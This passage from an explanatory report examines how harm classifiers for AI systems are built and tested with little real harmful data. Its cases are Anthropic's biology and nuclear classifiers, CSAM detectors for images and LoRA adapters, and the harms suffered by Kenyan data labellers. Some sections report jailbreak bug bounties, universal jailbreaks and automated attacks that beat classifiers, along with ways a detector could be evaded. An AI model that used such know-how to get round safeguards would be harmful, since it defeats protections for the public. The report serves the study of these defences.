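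The final version replaces the smaller classifier with a probe, which costs almost nothing to run because the chatbot has already computed the internal activity that the probe reads. The difficulty is in training it. Each training conversation has one label, but the probe has to give a score at every token. If two conversations begin identically and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the score for the shared opening toward 50%, although the opening is harmless. The team's solution averages the scores over 16 tokens at a time and gives each position *t* a weight in training that depends on its averaged score *z*:

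weight of *t* = exp(*zₜ*) / sum of exp(*z*) over all positions

A position with a score of 3 then counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. The penalty is almost zero for scoring the opening of a harmful conversation as harmless, but very large for a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation. The probe was trained on about a quarter of the synthetic data used for the classifiers, and adding more data did not improve it.

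When the probe's score is high enough, which happened for about 5.5% of traffic, a larger classifier also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. The table compares the four designs. A serious failure is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

| System | Serious failures | Attack attempts | Failures per 100,000 attempts | Live traffic refused | Relative running cost |
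|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.87 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.89 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.88 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.51 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final system's lead over the others could easily be luck. At the oldest system's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four failures on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. There is better evidence that reading both sides of the conversation helps. The three systems that do so had eight failures in 993,000 attempts together, less than half the oldest system's rate. Even this comparison isn't exact, because the attack programmes changed over time, with new questions and larger rewards. Experts working outside the bounty found universal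 jailbreaks for the third system, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month-long trial in December 2025, in which the system scored live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic describes it as an 87% drop from the original system, but the baseline is the earlier 0.38-point rise, which came from a small sample and a different set of rules. A version of the old design built for the new tests refused only 0.073% of live traffic, so most of the drop preceded the new architecture. The redesign mainly reduced cost and improved resistance to attack.

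The new classifiers also weren't developed purely on synthetic data. *Constitutional Classifiers++* states that the team tested the probes on conversations from red-teamers whose attacks had never been used to train classifiers, which implies that other red-teamers' attacks had been. The team also used records of internal red teaming to set the threshold for the smaller classifier. The paper warns that a developer who relies only on synthetic tests can build a system that does well on a limited set of cases and badly elsewhere.

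### The biology classifiers in 2026

Anthropic still builds its classifiers this way. When it released Claude Fable 5, it judged that the model could seriously help someone develop a biological weapon, so it diverted almost all biology questions to a less capable model, Opus 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company then narrowed this restriction. Staff rewrote the constitution to describe in detail which harmless uses are allowed, asked a range of experts for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, this cut diverted biology requests by about 85%.

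The revision took only several weeks. But most of the false alarms came from a boundary Anthropic deliberately set too wide, so the 85% doesn't measure how well synthetic data teaches a difficult distinction. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful requests, but gives no detection rate. The system still diverts questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, because the same work can serve medicine or weapons. Better examples can't fully solve that problem, since two people with opposite intentions may send the same message.

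Automated systems have also started to replace people in the attacks. In October 2026, Anthropic reported testing an automated attack system on three generations of its biological-weapons classifiers, using the same eight questions as its recent bug bounties. Across the 24 pairs of question and classifier, the system beat the best human submission in 23 and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks or months. This suggests that a developer can now find most weaknesses without paying people to elicit harmful answers. The chatbot still has to produce harmful answers during testing, because an attack succeeds only if it does.

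A mistake at Anthropic gives some idea of how rare real examples are. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's August 2026 risk report. For 11 months, the biology classifiers did not run on conversations between Claude and about 50,000 people who were rating or testing it for outside vendors. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message these people had sent, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. The company's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red teaming.

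These contractors weren't typical users, and the check may have missed well-disguised requests. Even so, 62 unexplained transcripts from about 133 million exchanges would be far too few to train on, and some of those may be harmless too. If genuine attempts by customers are anywhere near this rare, nearly all of the 0.05% of requests that the classifiers refuse must be false alarms.

Real cases still influence the safeguards. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers attempts at biological misuse among the operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic says it used what it learned to strengthen its defences. A handful of cases can reveal a tactic that the people writing the rules hadn't thought of, though so few can't teach a classifier the whole subject.

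Anthropic does not rely on the classifiers alone. According to its February 2026 risk report, it removed some material from its models' training data to weaken dangerous abilities, but thinks a sophisticated attacker who obtained the model itself could plausibly restore them by fine-tuning. It exempts some vetted customers from the biology classifiers. It also sends identical test prompts to every cloud platform that offers Claude, to check that they all block the same content. The contractor episode shows why such checks matter, because a classifier can't detect harmful content when it isn't running, regardless of its training data.

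### A nuclear classifier without the secrets

Nuclear weapons add a legal obstacle, because the people best able to recognise a dangerous question work for governments and can't share much of what they know with a private company. Anthropic also did not want to hand over its users' conversations. Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile, avoided both problems in building a classifier that Anthropic announced in August 2025.

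NNSA staff spent a year attacking Claude models in a secure environment. They then wrote a list of risk indicators, signs that separate a worrying conversation about weapons development from a harmless one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They kept the list at a classification level that let them share it with Anthropic, whose staff turned it into a classifier. The list took the place of classified examples because it gave Anthropic the experts' judgment about what to look for without the technical details behind it.

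To test the classifier, Anthropic took example prompts from the NNSA and generated hundreds more, some concerning and some benign. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the agency, which checked whether the scores matched the correct labels. The two sides then refined the classifier and repeated the process. This gave the agency a second way to pass on its knowledge, since an expert can mark a result as wrong without explaining why. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons* reports that the test used more than 300 prompts and gives privacy as the reason for not using real conversations.

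It is less clear what the classifier learned from. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that Anthropic used synthetic prompts for both training and testing, while Anthropic mentions them only for testing. If Anthropic only gave a model the list of indicators, this would be close to description-only training. Either way, the project needed harmful questions but not necessarily the more dangerous answers.

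### What 300 prompts can show

The classifier detected 94.8% of the concerning synthetic prompts, flagged none of the benign ones, and classified 96.2% of all the synthetic prompts correctly. Anthropic took these results to suggest that the system would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions.

The published figures allow a rough check of that claim. The calculation that follows is an inference from them, since the announcement does not give the mix of prompts. If *c* is the share of concerning prompts, the only errors were the 5.2% of them that the classifier missed, so

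0.052 × *c* = 1 − 0.962 = 0.038

and *c* is about 0.73. In a set of 300, that makes about 219 concerning prompts, of which the classifier missed 11 or so, and only about 81 benign ones.

Zero false positives on 80 benign prompts does not establish that the classifier's false positive rate is very low. If the true rate is *f*, the chance of making no mistakes on 80 independent prompts is (1 − *f*)⁸⁰, which stays above 5% until *f* reaches about 3.7%. At that rate, the classifier would wrongly flag about 3,700 of every 100,000 harmless conversations about nuclear subjects. The real rate may be far lower, but to show with the same confidence that it is below 0.1%, Anthropic would have needed about 3,000 benign prompts without an error.

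| Benign prompts, all judged correctly | Highest false positive rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 80 | 3.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Even the larger tests predict live performance only if real conversations resemble the test prompts, and Claude's did not. When Anthropic ran the classifier on a portion of Claude's traffic, it flagged conversations about the news. Events in the Middle East had drawn attention to nuclear weapons, and people were asking Claude about them. The company caught these errors by then summarising several flagged conversations together, which made it obvious that the users were discussing current events. Anthropic concluded that real conversations often fall into grey areas that are hard to capture in synthetic data.

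This failure occurred because people who write benign prompts about nuclear subjects think of reactors, cancer treatment and arms-control policy, but can't anticipate future news. Live traffic supplies these harmless cases without anyone having to write them, and the main obstacle to using them is privacy. The most useful real data for this classifier may have been ordinary conversations rather than genuine attempts to build a bomb.

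There is less evidence that the classifier catches real misuse. Anthropic says that it performed well on live traffic, and gives one example of a success. Some of the company's red-teamers, who didn't know the classifier was running, sent Claude deliberately worrying prompts, and the classifier flagged them. This was a fairer test than the synthetic set because the testers hadn't written their prompts to suit the classifier, but they were Anthropic employees imagining what a weapons builder might ask. The company has not published a recall figure for live traffic, and would have difficulty calculating one, because nobody knows how many dangerous conversations the classifier missed.

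Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, dismissed Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help anyone build a nuclear weapon as a magic trick and security theatre in comments to the magazine WIRED. She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect.

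Anthropic justifies the project by saying that as models become more capable, developers need to monitor whether they can give users dangerous technical knowledge. A model might eventually work out missing details from published physics and engineering, and building the classifier early means it would be in place if that happens. The classifier also checks what people ask, so it can alert the company to someone trying to build a weapon even if Claude couldn't help them.

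These replies justify having a classifier, but they don't show how much danger it prevents today. That depends on what the NNSA's staff got Claude to produce during their year of testing, and Anthropic's announcement does not report their findings. Khlaaf's point about training data also applies to the classifier. Neither the model that generated the test prompts nor the list of indicators contained the most sensitive details, so the test is least informative about conversations that only a weapons designer would recognise as dangerous. It is more informative about a novice's cruder attempts, which Anthropic's chemical and biological classifiers also mainly aim to stop.

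## Child abuse imagery, where making examples is a crime

Anthropic could have a model write thousands of answers about chemical weapons and train a classifier on them, but a developer who did the same with child sexual abuse material (CSAM) would commit a crime with the first image. The law therefore creates a rough natural experiment. Developers still have to detect CSAM, but nearly all of them are barred from generating it, eliciting it from a model or keeping their own collections of real examples. They have found ways to detect it without making new images, but the best-tested ones depend on material from real abuse, held by a few authorised organisations.

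### What the law forbids

US federal law makes it a crime to knowingly possess child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The definition (18 U.S.C. § 2256) includes computer-generated images that look the same as images of a real child. Testing is restricted too. In *Evaluation without Generation*, Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) state that even attempting to generate CSAM is unlawful in the United States, regardless of intent or success. They cite a general paper on model evaluation rather than a statute, but they designed their whole method around the restriction. The law on wholly artificial images may be less settled than they suggest. In *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive*, Gullon-Scott (2026) argues that a US ruling on such images would fail in Britain.

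British law is stricter as written. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) confirms that creating, possessing or distributing abuse images is illegal even if AI made them. The Protection of Children Act 1978 covers any image that appears to be a photograph, so a synthetic example is as illegal as a real one.

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* extends this to the tools, with up to five years in prison for making, adapting, possessing or supplying a program for creating abuse images. There are defences for people investigating crime, for the intelligence agencies and for Ofcom, the communications regulator, but none specifically for AI developers. According to the factsheet, the offence is aimed at offenders who optimise models for abuse imagery and won't criminalise developers. However, the wording still seems to cover a researcher who trains such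 a model to test a detector. The offence was not yet in force in the August 2026 text of the Act.

The Home Office minister Hanson (2025) acknowledged in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that existing law either blocked companies from testing whether a model could produce abuse images or exposed them to serious legal risk if they did. As a result, they couldn't tell when a safeguard had failed or whether a fix had worked. The government responded with a "technology testing defence" for testers whom the Secretary of State authorises. The defence can also cover testing for extreme pornography, intimate images made without consent, and advice on grooming children.

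The Act does not itself authorise anyone to test models. The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* explains that ministers must set up the defence through regulations, which Parliament must approve in draft. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records that the government promised the House of Lords strict conditions for testers and said that breaking them might become a separate crime. The May 2026 factsheet describes only the power to permit testing and names no authorised tester. Until the regulations are in force, a developer who wants to test a model this way has no more protection than before the Act.

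### Matching known images

The oldest solution, matching files by hash, needs no machine learning. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. Child-safety tools often use perceptual hashes, which stay nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses an image. Suppose a known abuse image has the code 10110010 and an uploaded file has the code 10110110. The codes differ in one of eight digits, so a program that tolerates one difference reports a match. Real codes are much longer. PDQ, a hashing tool from Meta that OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* lists for developers, uses 256 binary digits.

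With only the list of codes, a company can recognise an image without having held a copy, much as Anthropic used the nuclear agency's risk indicators without the secrets behind them. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives reports of abuse material from technology companies, supplies such lists in the United States, and the Internet Watch Foundation offers a matching service in Britain.

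A hash carries much less information than a risk indicator, though. It identifies one image but doesn't describe what makes that image abusive. A new photograph of the same kind of abuse will normally have an unrelated hash, so the program finds no match. In learning theory terms, the system has memorised its harmful examples and can't generalise from them.

The British border force can use this method to check a phone in about 15 seconds without showing the officer any images. The scan compares the phone against a database that the Home Office has built from millions of files police found in their investigations. According to the factsheet, the scan will miss criminal material that isn't in the database, such as a recording someone has just made.

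Generative AI makes this gap more serious because a model can produce a new image every time. Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* that matching against a database of known content can't flag these new images. NCMEC received 4,700 reports of AI-generated abuse material in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024, according to figures that Suriyakumar and colleagues cite.

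Martin (2026), in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*, reports that the UK regulator Ofcom will require large platforms to look for abuse images that nobody has fingerprinted, though only in content that users share publicly. The rules take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them. To comply, a platform will in practice need a harm classifier that can judge images it has never seen before.

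### Training on real cases

The most direct way to train that classifier is to work with an organisation that already holds the images. OpenAI used to rely on hash matching and a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, as OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation and abuse* describes. In November 2026 it released its own image classifier, announced in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. NCMEC helped design the classifier and made it possible to train and test it on access-controlled data from past cases. These are real examples, although OpenAI didn't have to create or gather its own collection.

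OpenAI estimated from images its users had uploaded that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Each flag would then be about twice as likely to be correct. If the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 100 of them showed abuse, the new one would flag 520 to find the same 100, raising precision from 10% to 19%. Fewer false flags matter to reviewers, who can be traumatized by looking at flagged images, and to users whose innocent photographs might be flagged.

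The estimate doesn't reveal how many abusive images both tools missed. Finding the same number as before means that recall on live uploads hasn't changed much, whatever it was. Tests by outside companies measured different things and don't settle the question either:

- At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material, which is a measure of precision.
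- At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. That depends on the company's rules as well as on the classifier.
- SafetyKit found that the classifier caught 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. This is a recall figure, but for one type of image.

OpenAI did publish recall for different groups of children. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main signal caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing a Black child, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. The classifier was therefore two and a half to four times as likely to miss an image tagged as showing a Black child (38.7% missed, compared with 9.7% to 15.5%). The racial tags are estimates and follow US categories, which Rodriguez and colleagues point out are a poor guide to appearance.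 Tagging errors alone are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

Nobody outside the project can say what caused it. If the case files contain too few images of Black children, OpenAI can't generate more, as the HaloGuard team could for a neglected language, because making abuse images is a crime. OpenAI can ask NCMEC and other authorised bodies for more real cases, or give the existing ones more weight in training. It could also lower the classifier's threshold and accept more false alarms. If the classifier instead struggles to judge the age of Black children, ordinary lawful photographs might be enough to fix it.

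### Combining lawful signals

That last possibility suggests a way to build a detector without any abuse images. A developer can train one model on lawful photographs to estimate a person's age and another on lawful adult material to recognise sexual content, then flag an image when the first estimates that the person is a minor and the second detects sexual content. In theory, the two models together describe what the developer is looking for, much as a written rule does.

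The age estimator and the adult-content detector must both respond to an abusive image for the pair to catch it. If each catches 90% of the relevant images and their mistakes are independent, the pair catches 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. An age estimator that relies on faces will fail when the child's face is out of view, and an adult-content detector may not respond to an abusive image without nudity.

Combining two detectors reduces false alarms mainly on ordinary images. If each has a 5% false positive rate and their errors are independent, both would be wrong about only 0.25% of those images. But the sexual-content detector is right to respond to legal pornography with a young-looking adult, so only the age estimator can prevent a false alarm. Similarly, the age estimator is right to respond to a family photograph of a toddler in the bath, so only the sexual-content detector can prevent one. In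 both cases the false positive rate is roughly that of a single detector on its most difficult material.

There is little published evidence on how accurate these combinations are on real cases, because only an organisation legally allowed to hold abuse images can measure it. OpenAI's figures don't fill the gap, since its classifier learned from real cases. The components have known biases. In *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) tested three widely used detectors of adult content and found that they wrongly flagged women more often than men, even in pictures of everyday activities. Errors also varied with skin tone. A combined system would inherit such faults, so building it without abuse images doesn't guarantee that it avoids the kind of disparity OpenAI found.

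Image generators can combine lawful pieces in the same way. Because of this, filtering the training data did not fully prevent abuse images in earlier work that Suriyakumar and colleagues cite. A generator's ability to do this does not show that a detector could, because a detector must work nearly every time to be useful, whereas a generator is dangerous even if the combination works only occasionally.

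### Testing a model without making an image

Platforms that host image models need to know whether an uploaded model can produce abuse images, but they can't test this by generating one. Most of these uploads are LoRA adapters, small files that change how an existing model behaves. An adapter may make a model produce watercolours or pictures of a particular person. Offenders exchange adapters they have trained on abuse images, sometimes images of a single child. The Internet Watch Foundation found a web page with links to models of this type that featured the likenesses of 128 named victims.

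The method that Suriyakumar and colleagues developed, called Gaussian probing, looks at what an adapter does inside the model. An image generator of the usual kind starts from random noise and removes it over many steps until a picture appears. The test uses the early part of the same machinery:

1. The program loads the adapter into the base model and feeds in random noise, with no prompt.
2. At each of *T* denoising steps, it records the activity *H* in certain internal layers.
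3. It averages the recordings over the steps, then repeats the process with fresh noise, *m* times in all, and averages again.
4. A simple classifier, which has learned from adapters of known type, labels the resulting list of numbers.

If Δ is the adapter and *νⱼ* is the *j*-th sample of noise, the list of numbers is

Φ(Δ) = (1/*m*) × sum over *j* of [(1/*T*) × sum over *t* of *H*⁽ᵗ⁾(Δ; *νⱼ*)]

The program never turns the internal numbers into a picture. In WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, Suriyakumar adds that the team never runs the model to the end. The team also chose not to search for the noise that would best separate the adapters, although related methods do. Such a search might find noise that leads to an abuse image, and a court might treat the search as intent to make one.

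When the weights change slightly, a layer's activity shifts by roughly the change in each weight times the activity's sensitivity to that weight, summed over all the weights. Changes that barely affect the model's computation therefore add little to the shift. This is an advantage over giving a classifier the adapter's raw numbers, which treats every change as equally important.

The team first tested the idea on lawful material. For each of three base models, with between 860 million and 12 billion parameters, they trained 1,000 adapters on harmless images and 1,000 on adult pornography, varying the settings at random. They scanned all the images beforehand with Thorn's detection tools because abuse images have turned up in public datasets. Both Gaussian probing and a classifier that used the raw weights separated the two groups well. When the test adapters came from datasets not used to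 train the classifier, raw weights did better than Gaussian probing on two of the three base models.

The raw-weight classifier succeeded on those two models partly by recognising the dataset instead of the content, since it could also tell two harmless datasets apart. Gaussian probing easily distinguished harmless datasets from pornographic ones, but could barely distinguish two harmless datasets, or two pornographic ones, from each other.

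In a test on adapters from CivitAI, a large hosting site, people who made sexual adapters tended to use settings that changed the model more, so the size of the changes alone was a good clue that an adapter was sexual. When the team rescaled every adapter to the same size, the AUROC of the raw-weight classifier fell from 0.920 to 0.832, while that of Gaussian probing rose from 0.924 to 0.943. An offender can alter an adapter's size without altering what it does, so a detector that depends on size won't stay effective for long.

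### The field test

To test whether the method detects abuse and not just pornography, the team needed adapters that offenders had trained on abuse images. Authorised organisations held 126 of them, and the researchers report that they never possessed these adapters or any abuse images. They compared the 126 with about 1,000 adapters from CivitAI, some harmless and some pornographic. They repeatedly trained the classifier on part of the combined collection and tested it on the rest.

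Gaussian probing identified every abuse adapter. The fourth column below gives the lowest true recall that would still produce a perfect score at least 5% of the time. It is calculated from the sample sizes, using the same standard as the earlier table on the nuclear classifier.

| Base model | Abuse adapters | Identified | Lowest recall still plausible | Harmless adapters wrongly labelled as abuse |
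|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 18 | 85% | Under 1% |
| SDXL 1.0 | 34 | 34 | 92% | Under 1% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 74 | 96% | 4.2% |

Even those lower limits assume that future adapters resemble the ones in the test. WebWire describes the method as 100% accurate at identifying abuse adapters, but that figure is the recall in this sample. Suriyakumar and colleagues more carefully treat the results as evidence that the groups are separable in the available data, and do not claim near-perfect detection in use.

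The false alarms could be harder to deal with than they appear from the table. A site that received 100,000 harmless FLUX adapters would wrongly flag about 4,200 of them. A reviewer can judge a flagged message by reading it, but the obvious way to check a flagged adapter is to generate some images with it, which the law forbids. The FLUX rate may be higher partly because security and computing limits restricted the team to four noise samples per adapter, compared with 512 for the other two models. The classifier also labelled roughly 2% to 4% of the pornographic adapters as abuse. Some of those may have been trained on abuse images, but the team couldn't tell without the training data.

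Gaussian probing generates nothing, but it still depends on harmful examples. The classifier learned to recognize abuse adapters from existing ones, which were trained on images of abused children that offenders had collected. Its examples are models instead of images, but someone still has to keep those models. An earlier image-free method needed a small set of images of the target content, which made it unusable here.

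The team also tested Gaussian probing only as a way to detect adapters trained directly on abuse material, not harmful combinations of innocent adapters or abilities that a base model already has. A developer still can't use it to find out whether a new image generator can produce abuse images, so authorised testing like Britain's would remain useful even if Gaussian probing worked perfectly.

### Reading the adapter alone

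In July 2026, Africa and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute went further and used no abuse material at any stage. Their method reads the adapter file, without running the model, and looks for the main thing the adapter adds.

In their simplified account, an adapter changes a layer's weights by

Δ*W* = *γ* *w* *a*ᵀ

where *a* is the cue that activates the adapter, *w* is the direction in which it pushes the model's internal activity, and *γ* is the strength of the push. For an input *x*, the adapter adds *γ*(*a* · *x*)*w*. Changing the trigger word changes *a*, and rescaling the file changes *γ*, but the addition still lies along *w*. Real adapters are less tidy, so the program calculates the strongest output direction in each layer, which the team calls *u*₁, and gives these directions to a simple classifier.

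On 957 harmless adapters covering seven kinds of subject, including birds, textures and faces, this classifier had an average AUROC of 0.976. It performed about as well as Gaussian probing on the same adapters and didn't need a GPU. For the subject closest to abuse detection, the team trained 300 adapters on synthetic faces of children, youths and adults, and the classifier distinguished the three groups with an AUROC of 0.993. The team could predict the training settings from *u*₁ no better than chance, so the method seems to detect what an adapter was trained on, not how it was trained.

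This would be useful to platforms because uploaders' own descriptions are often incomplete and can be false. Africa and colleagues collected data on 63,288 adapters from one site and found detailed training records for only about a fifth of them.

But the 0.993 measures whether the classifier can recognise an adapter trained on children's faces, not whether it can recognise abuse. An illustrator's adapter for a children's book might well trigger it. A platform would have to add a second test for sexual content, which brings back the problem of combining lawful signals. Nobody has tested this method on an abuse adapter, and the earlier results give some reason for caution. The raw-weight classifier in Suriyakumar and colleagues' study did very well on adapters they had trained themselves, but its AUROC for detecting the real abuse adapters was only 0.68 to 0.87. *u*₁ is a better-designed summary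 than raw weights and might still work on abuse adapters, but good results on harmless adapters can't establish that.

### What outsiders can't check

The methods differ in how much abuse material they depend on, and this largely determines who could repeat the tests.

| Method | Abuse material used | Who could repeat the published test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's classifier | Images from past cases | Only someone with access to the same case files |
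| Age estimation with adult-content detection | None in training | Anyone for the parts, but only authorised bodies for real cases |
| Gaussian probing | 126 adapters trained on abuse images | Only someone with access to those adapters |
| Reading adapter weights | None | Any researcher, on harmless adapters |

So the evidence that is easiest to check is about proxies, and outsiders have to take the evidence about abuse itself largely on trust. Until recently, they had little such evidence at all. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* describes the models that platforms use to detect abuse images and grooming as black boxes, with little standard information on where they fail. OpenAI departed from this practice by publishing a model card, a document that sets out a model's training, intended uses and test results. Rodriguez and colleagues call it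 the first of its kind in the field.

Outside researchers can't rerun the tests reported in a model card. They can't look at the labels to see whether OpenAI and NCMEC drew the line between abuse and lawful images sensibly, or check that the test set contains no near-copies of the training images. They also can't investigate why the classifier misses so many images of Black children. Rodriguez and colleagues expect similar biases in other companies' classifiers, but most of those companies publish nothing to compare. Classifiers trained on the Home Office's database probably behave differently.

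The classifier itself is easier to access. It is free, but ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that an organisation has to apply and must be able to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. An approved platform can therefore measure precision on its own uploads, as fal did, but not recall.

Some of the secrecy is deliberate and hard to object to. Suriyakumar and colleagues withheld where the abuse adapters came from and how they were verified, so that readers couldn't use the paper to find more. They asked researchers who find a way around the method to report it privately until the team has fixed it. They also planned to delete their pornographic datasets and adapters on publication, partly because some of the images might have been shared without consent. Deleting them is a reasonable precaution, but it means nobody can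 rerun even the lawful half of the study on the same files.

NCMEC or a police force could provide better evidence without releasing any images by running several companies' classifiers on one private test set. It could then publish each classifier's recall and false positive rates, broken down by age, skin tone and type of image. Outsiders would still have to trust the custodian's labels, but they could compare the classifiers, and a company that claimed to have closed a gap like the one for Black children would have to show it on images it hadn't chosen.

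## Case reports from collecting, labelling and storing harmful material

Only a few authorised organisations are allowed to hold child abuse images. AI developers have collected, labelled and stored other harmful material with far fewer controls, and journalists, courts and researchers have documented some of what went wrong. Case reports can establish that a failure is possible and how it happened, but they can't show how common such failures are, because few people write about labelling projects that harmed no one or datasets that caused no problems.

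### The people who labelled text for ChatGPT

In November 2021, OpenAI started sending tens of thousands of text passages to Sama, an outsourcing company with a Nairobi office. OpenAI needed labelled examples of violence, hate speech and sexual abuse to train a harm classifier, which it later built into ChatGPT. Perrigo (2023) described the project for TIME magazine in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, after reading payslips and internal documents and interviewing four of the workers.

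About three dozen people did the labelling, in three teams. All four interviewees said the work had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions after reading a graphic sexual passage, and said he read such things all week and by Friday was disturbed. Sama disputed much of what they said about their working conditions.

| | Workers and documents | Sama |
|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
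| Time for each passage | 2.2 to 3.6 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful, and for some only in groups | Individual or group sessions with licensed therapists, at any time |

The difference in pace matters because some passages ran to well over 1,000 words. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health. It had understood that workers could refuse any task without penalty and that their exposure to explicit text was limited. OpenAI therefore chose the text while Sama set the pace and the support, and neither company controlled everything a worker went through.

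The total workload was fairly small. OpenAI valued the contracts at about $150,000 and paid Sama $12.50 an hour, which implies around 12,000 hours of work. Split equally, that is some 330 hours, or about 37 shifts, for each worker. If this estimate is roughly right, the effects that the four workers described appeared after less than two months of full-time reading.

Four people out of about 36 are too few to show how common the effects were. The share affected could be anywhere from 11%, if everyone else was fine, to 100%, if no one was.

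In February 2022, Sama also started collecting violent and sexual images for OpenAI. It delivered 1,400 images for $787.50, or 56 cents each. A billing document listed some of them under OpenAI's category for child sexual abuse. Sama said that OpenAI had added illegal categories to its instructions after the work began. OpenAI said it had never wanted such images and blamed a miscommunication. It also said it had not opened the files, so it couldn't confirm what they contained. By either account, an informal instruction between the two companies led someone to look for material that is illegal to possess.

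Sama stopped the image work and cancelled its other OpenAI contracts eight months early. Workers told Perrigo that managers had also cited TIME's critical article that month about Sama's work for Facebook. The cancellation ended the workers' exposure but cost them money. The most junior had earned a basic $170 a month plus a bonus of about $70 for handling explicit content. Most workers moved to other projects without the bonus, and some lost their jobs.

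### Petitions and lawsuits in Kenya

In July 2023, four former ChatGPT labellers asked Kenya's parliament to investigate OpenAI and Sama and to regulate such work, as Musau (2023) reports in *Kenyan moderators behind ChatGPT want parliament to probe OpenAI, Sama over exploitation*. Their petition said they had received no psychosocial support and had developed post-traumatic stress disorder, depression, paranoia and insomnia. In ITWeb Africa's *OpenAI responds to Kenya's 'toxic work' petition*, OpenAI called the work challenging and said it shared wellness standards for annotators, but did not answer the specific claims. One petitioner, Alex Kairu, got a new job at Sama labelling images of cars. His mental health was getting worse by then, according to a report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, and he wished someone had asked what he was going through.

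The related lawsuits concern people who moderated Facebook posts for Sama. They are evidence about similar work for the same contractor, but not about building an AI filter. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *PTSD, depression and anxiety* covers a claim by 185 former moderators, 140 of whom had a medical examination. Claimants are more likely than their colleagues to be ill, so even careful examinations of all 185 couldn't show how common illness is among Facebook moderators in general.

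Facebook's owner, Meta, argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it, but lost on appeal in 2024 (ABC News, *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*). In April 2026 the labour court ruled in favour of 187 former moderators (Ground News, *Court Backs Facebook Moderators in Case Against Meta, Sama*, 2026). Muthoni covers a further suit in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. The dispute was still open in November, when a human rights group called for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing (Ngugi, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*, 2026).

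Sama no longer does this work, but other companies still need the labels. 404 Media's *AI Is African Intelligence* describes Michael Geoffrey Asia, a worker in Kenya who spent eight hours a day annotating pornography for an AI data company. He then worked a second job as the human behind supposedly automated sex chatbots.

### Clinical evidence on moderators

Systematic studies can do what interviews with a few workers can't, if they measure illness properly and compare moderators with similar people. Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *I've Seen Enough*, surveyed 166 moderators recruited through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. On average they spent three hours a day on potentially distressing material, and had about 13 unwanted memories of it in two weeks. On standard questionnaires, 26% scored above the threshold for probable PTSD and 48.5% above the one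 for depression. (One passage gives the PTSD figure as about half the sample, but that is the share among the 90 people who had experienced a qualifying trauma.)

This survey had no comparison group. A second survey compared 19 moderators in the Seattle area with 26 people in technical support or ordinary data labelling, and included interviews by trained clinical assessors. The two groups had similar ages, incomes and working hours.

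| Measure | Moderators | Support staff and labellers |
|---|---|---|
| Probable PTSD, questionnaire | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| PTSD, clinical interview | 5.3% (one person) | 0% |
| Average PTSD severity in the interview, from 0 to 80 | 4.86 | 0.04 |
| Probable depression, questionnaire | 42.1% | 30.8% |
| Moderate or severe physical symptoms | 89.5% | 50.0% |
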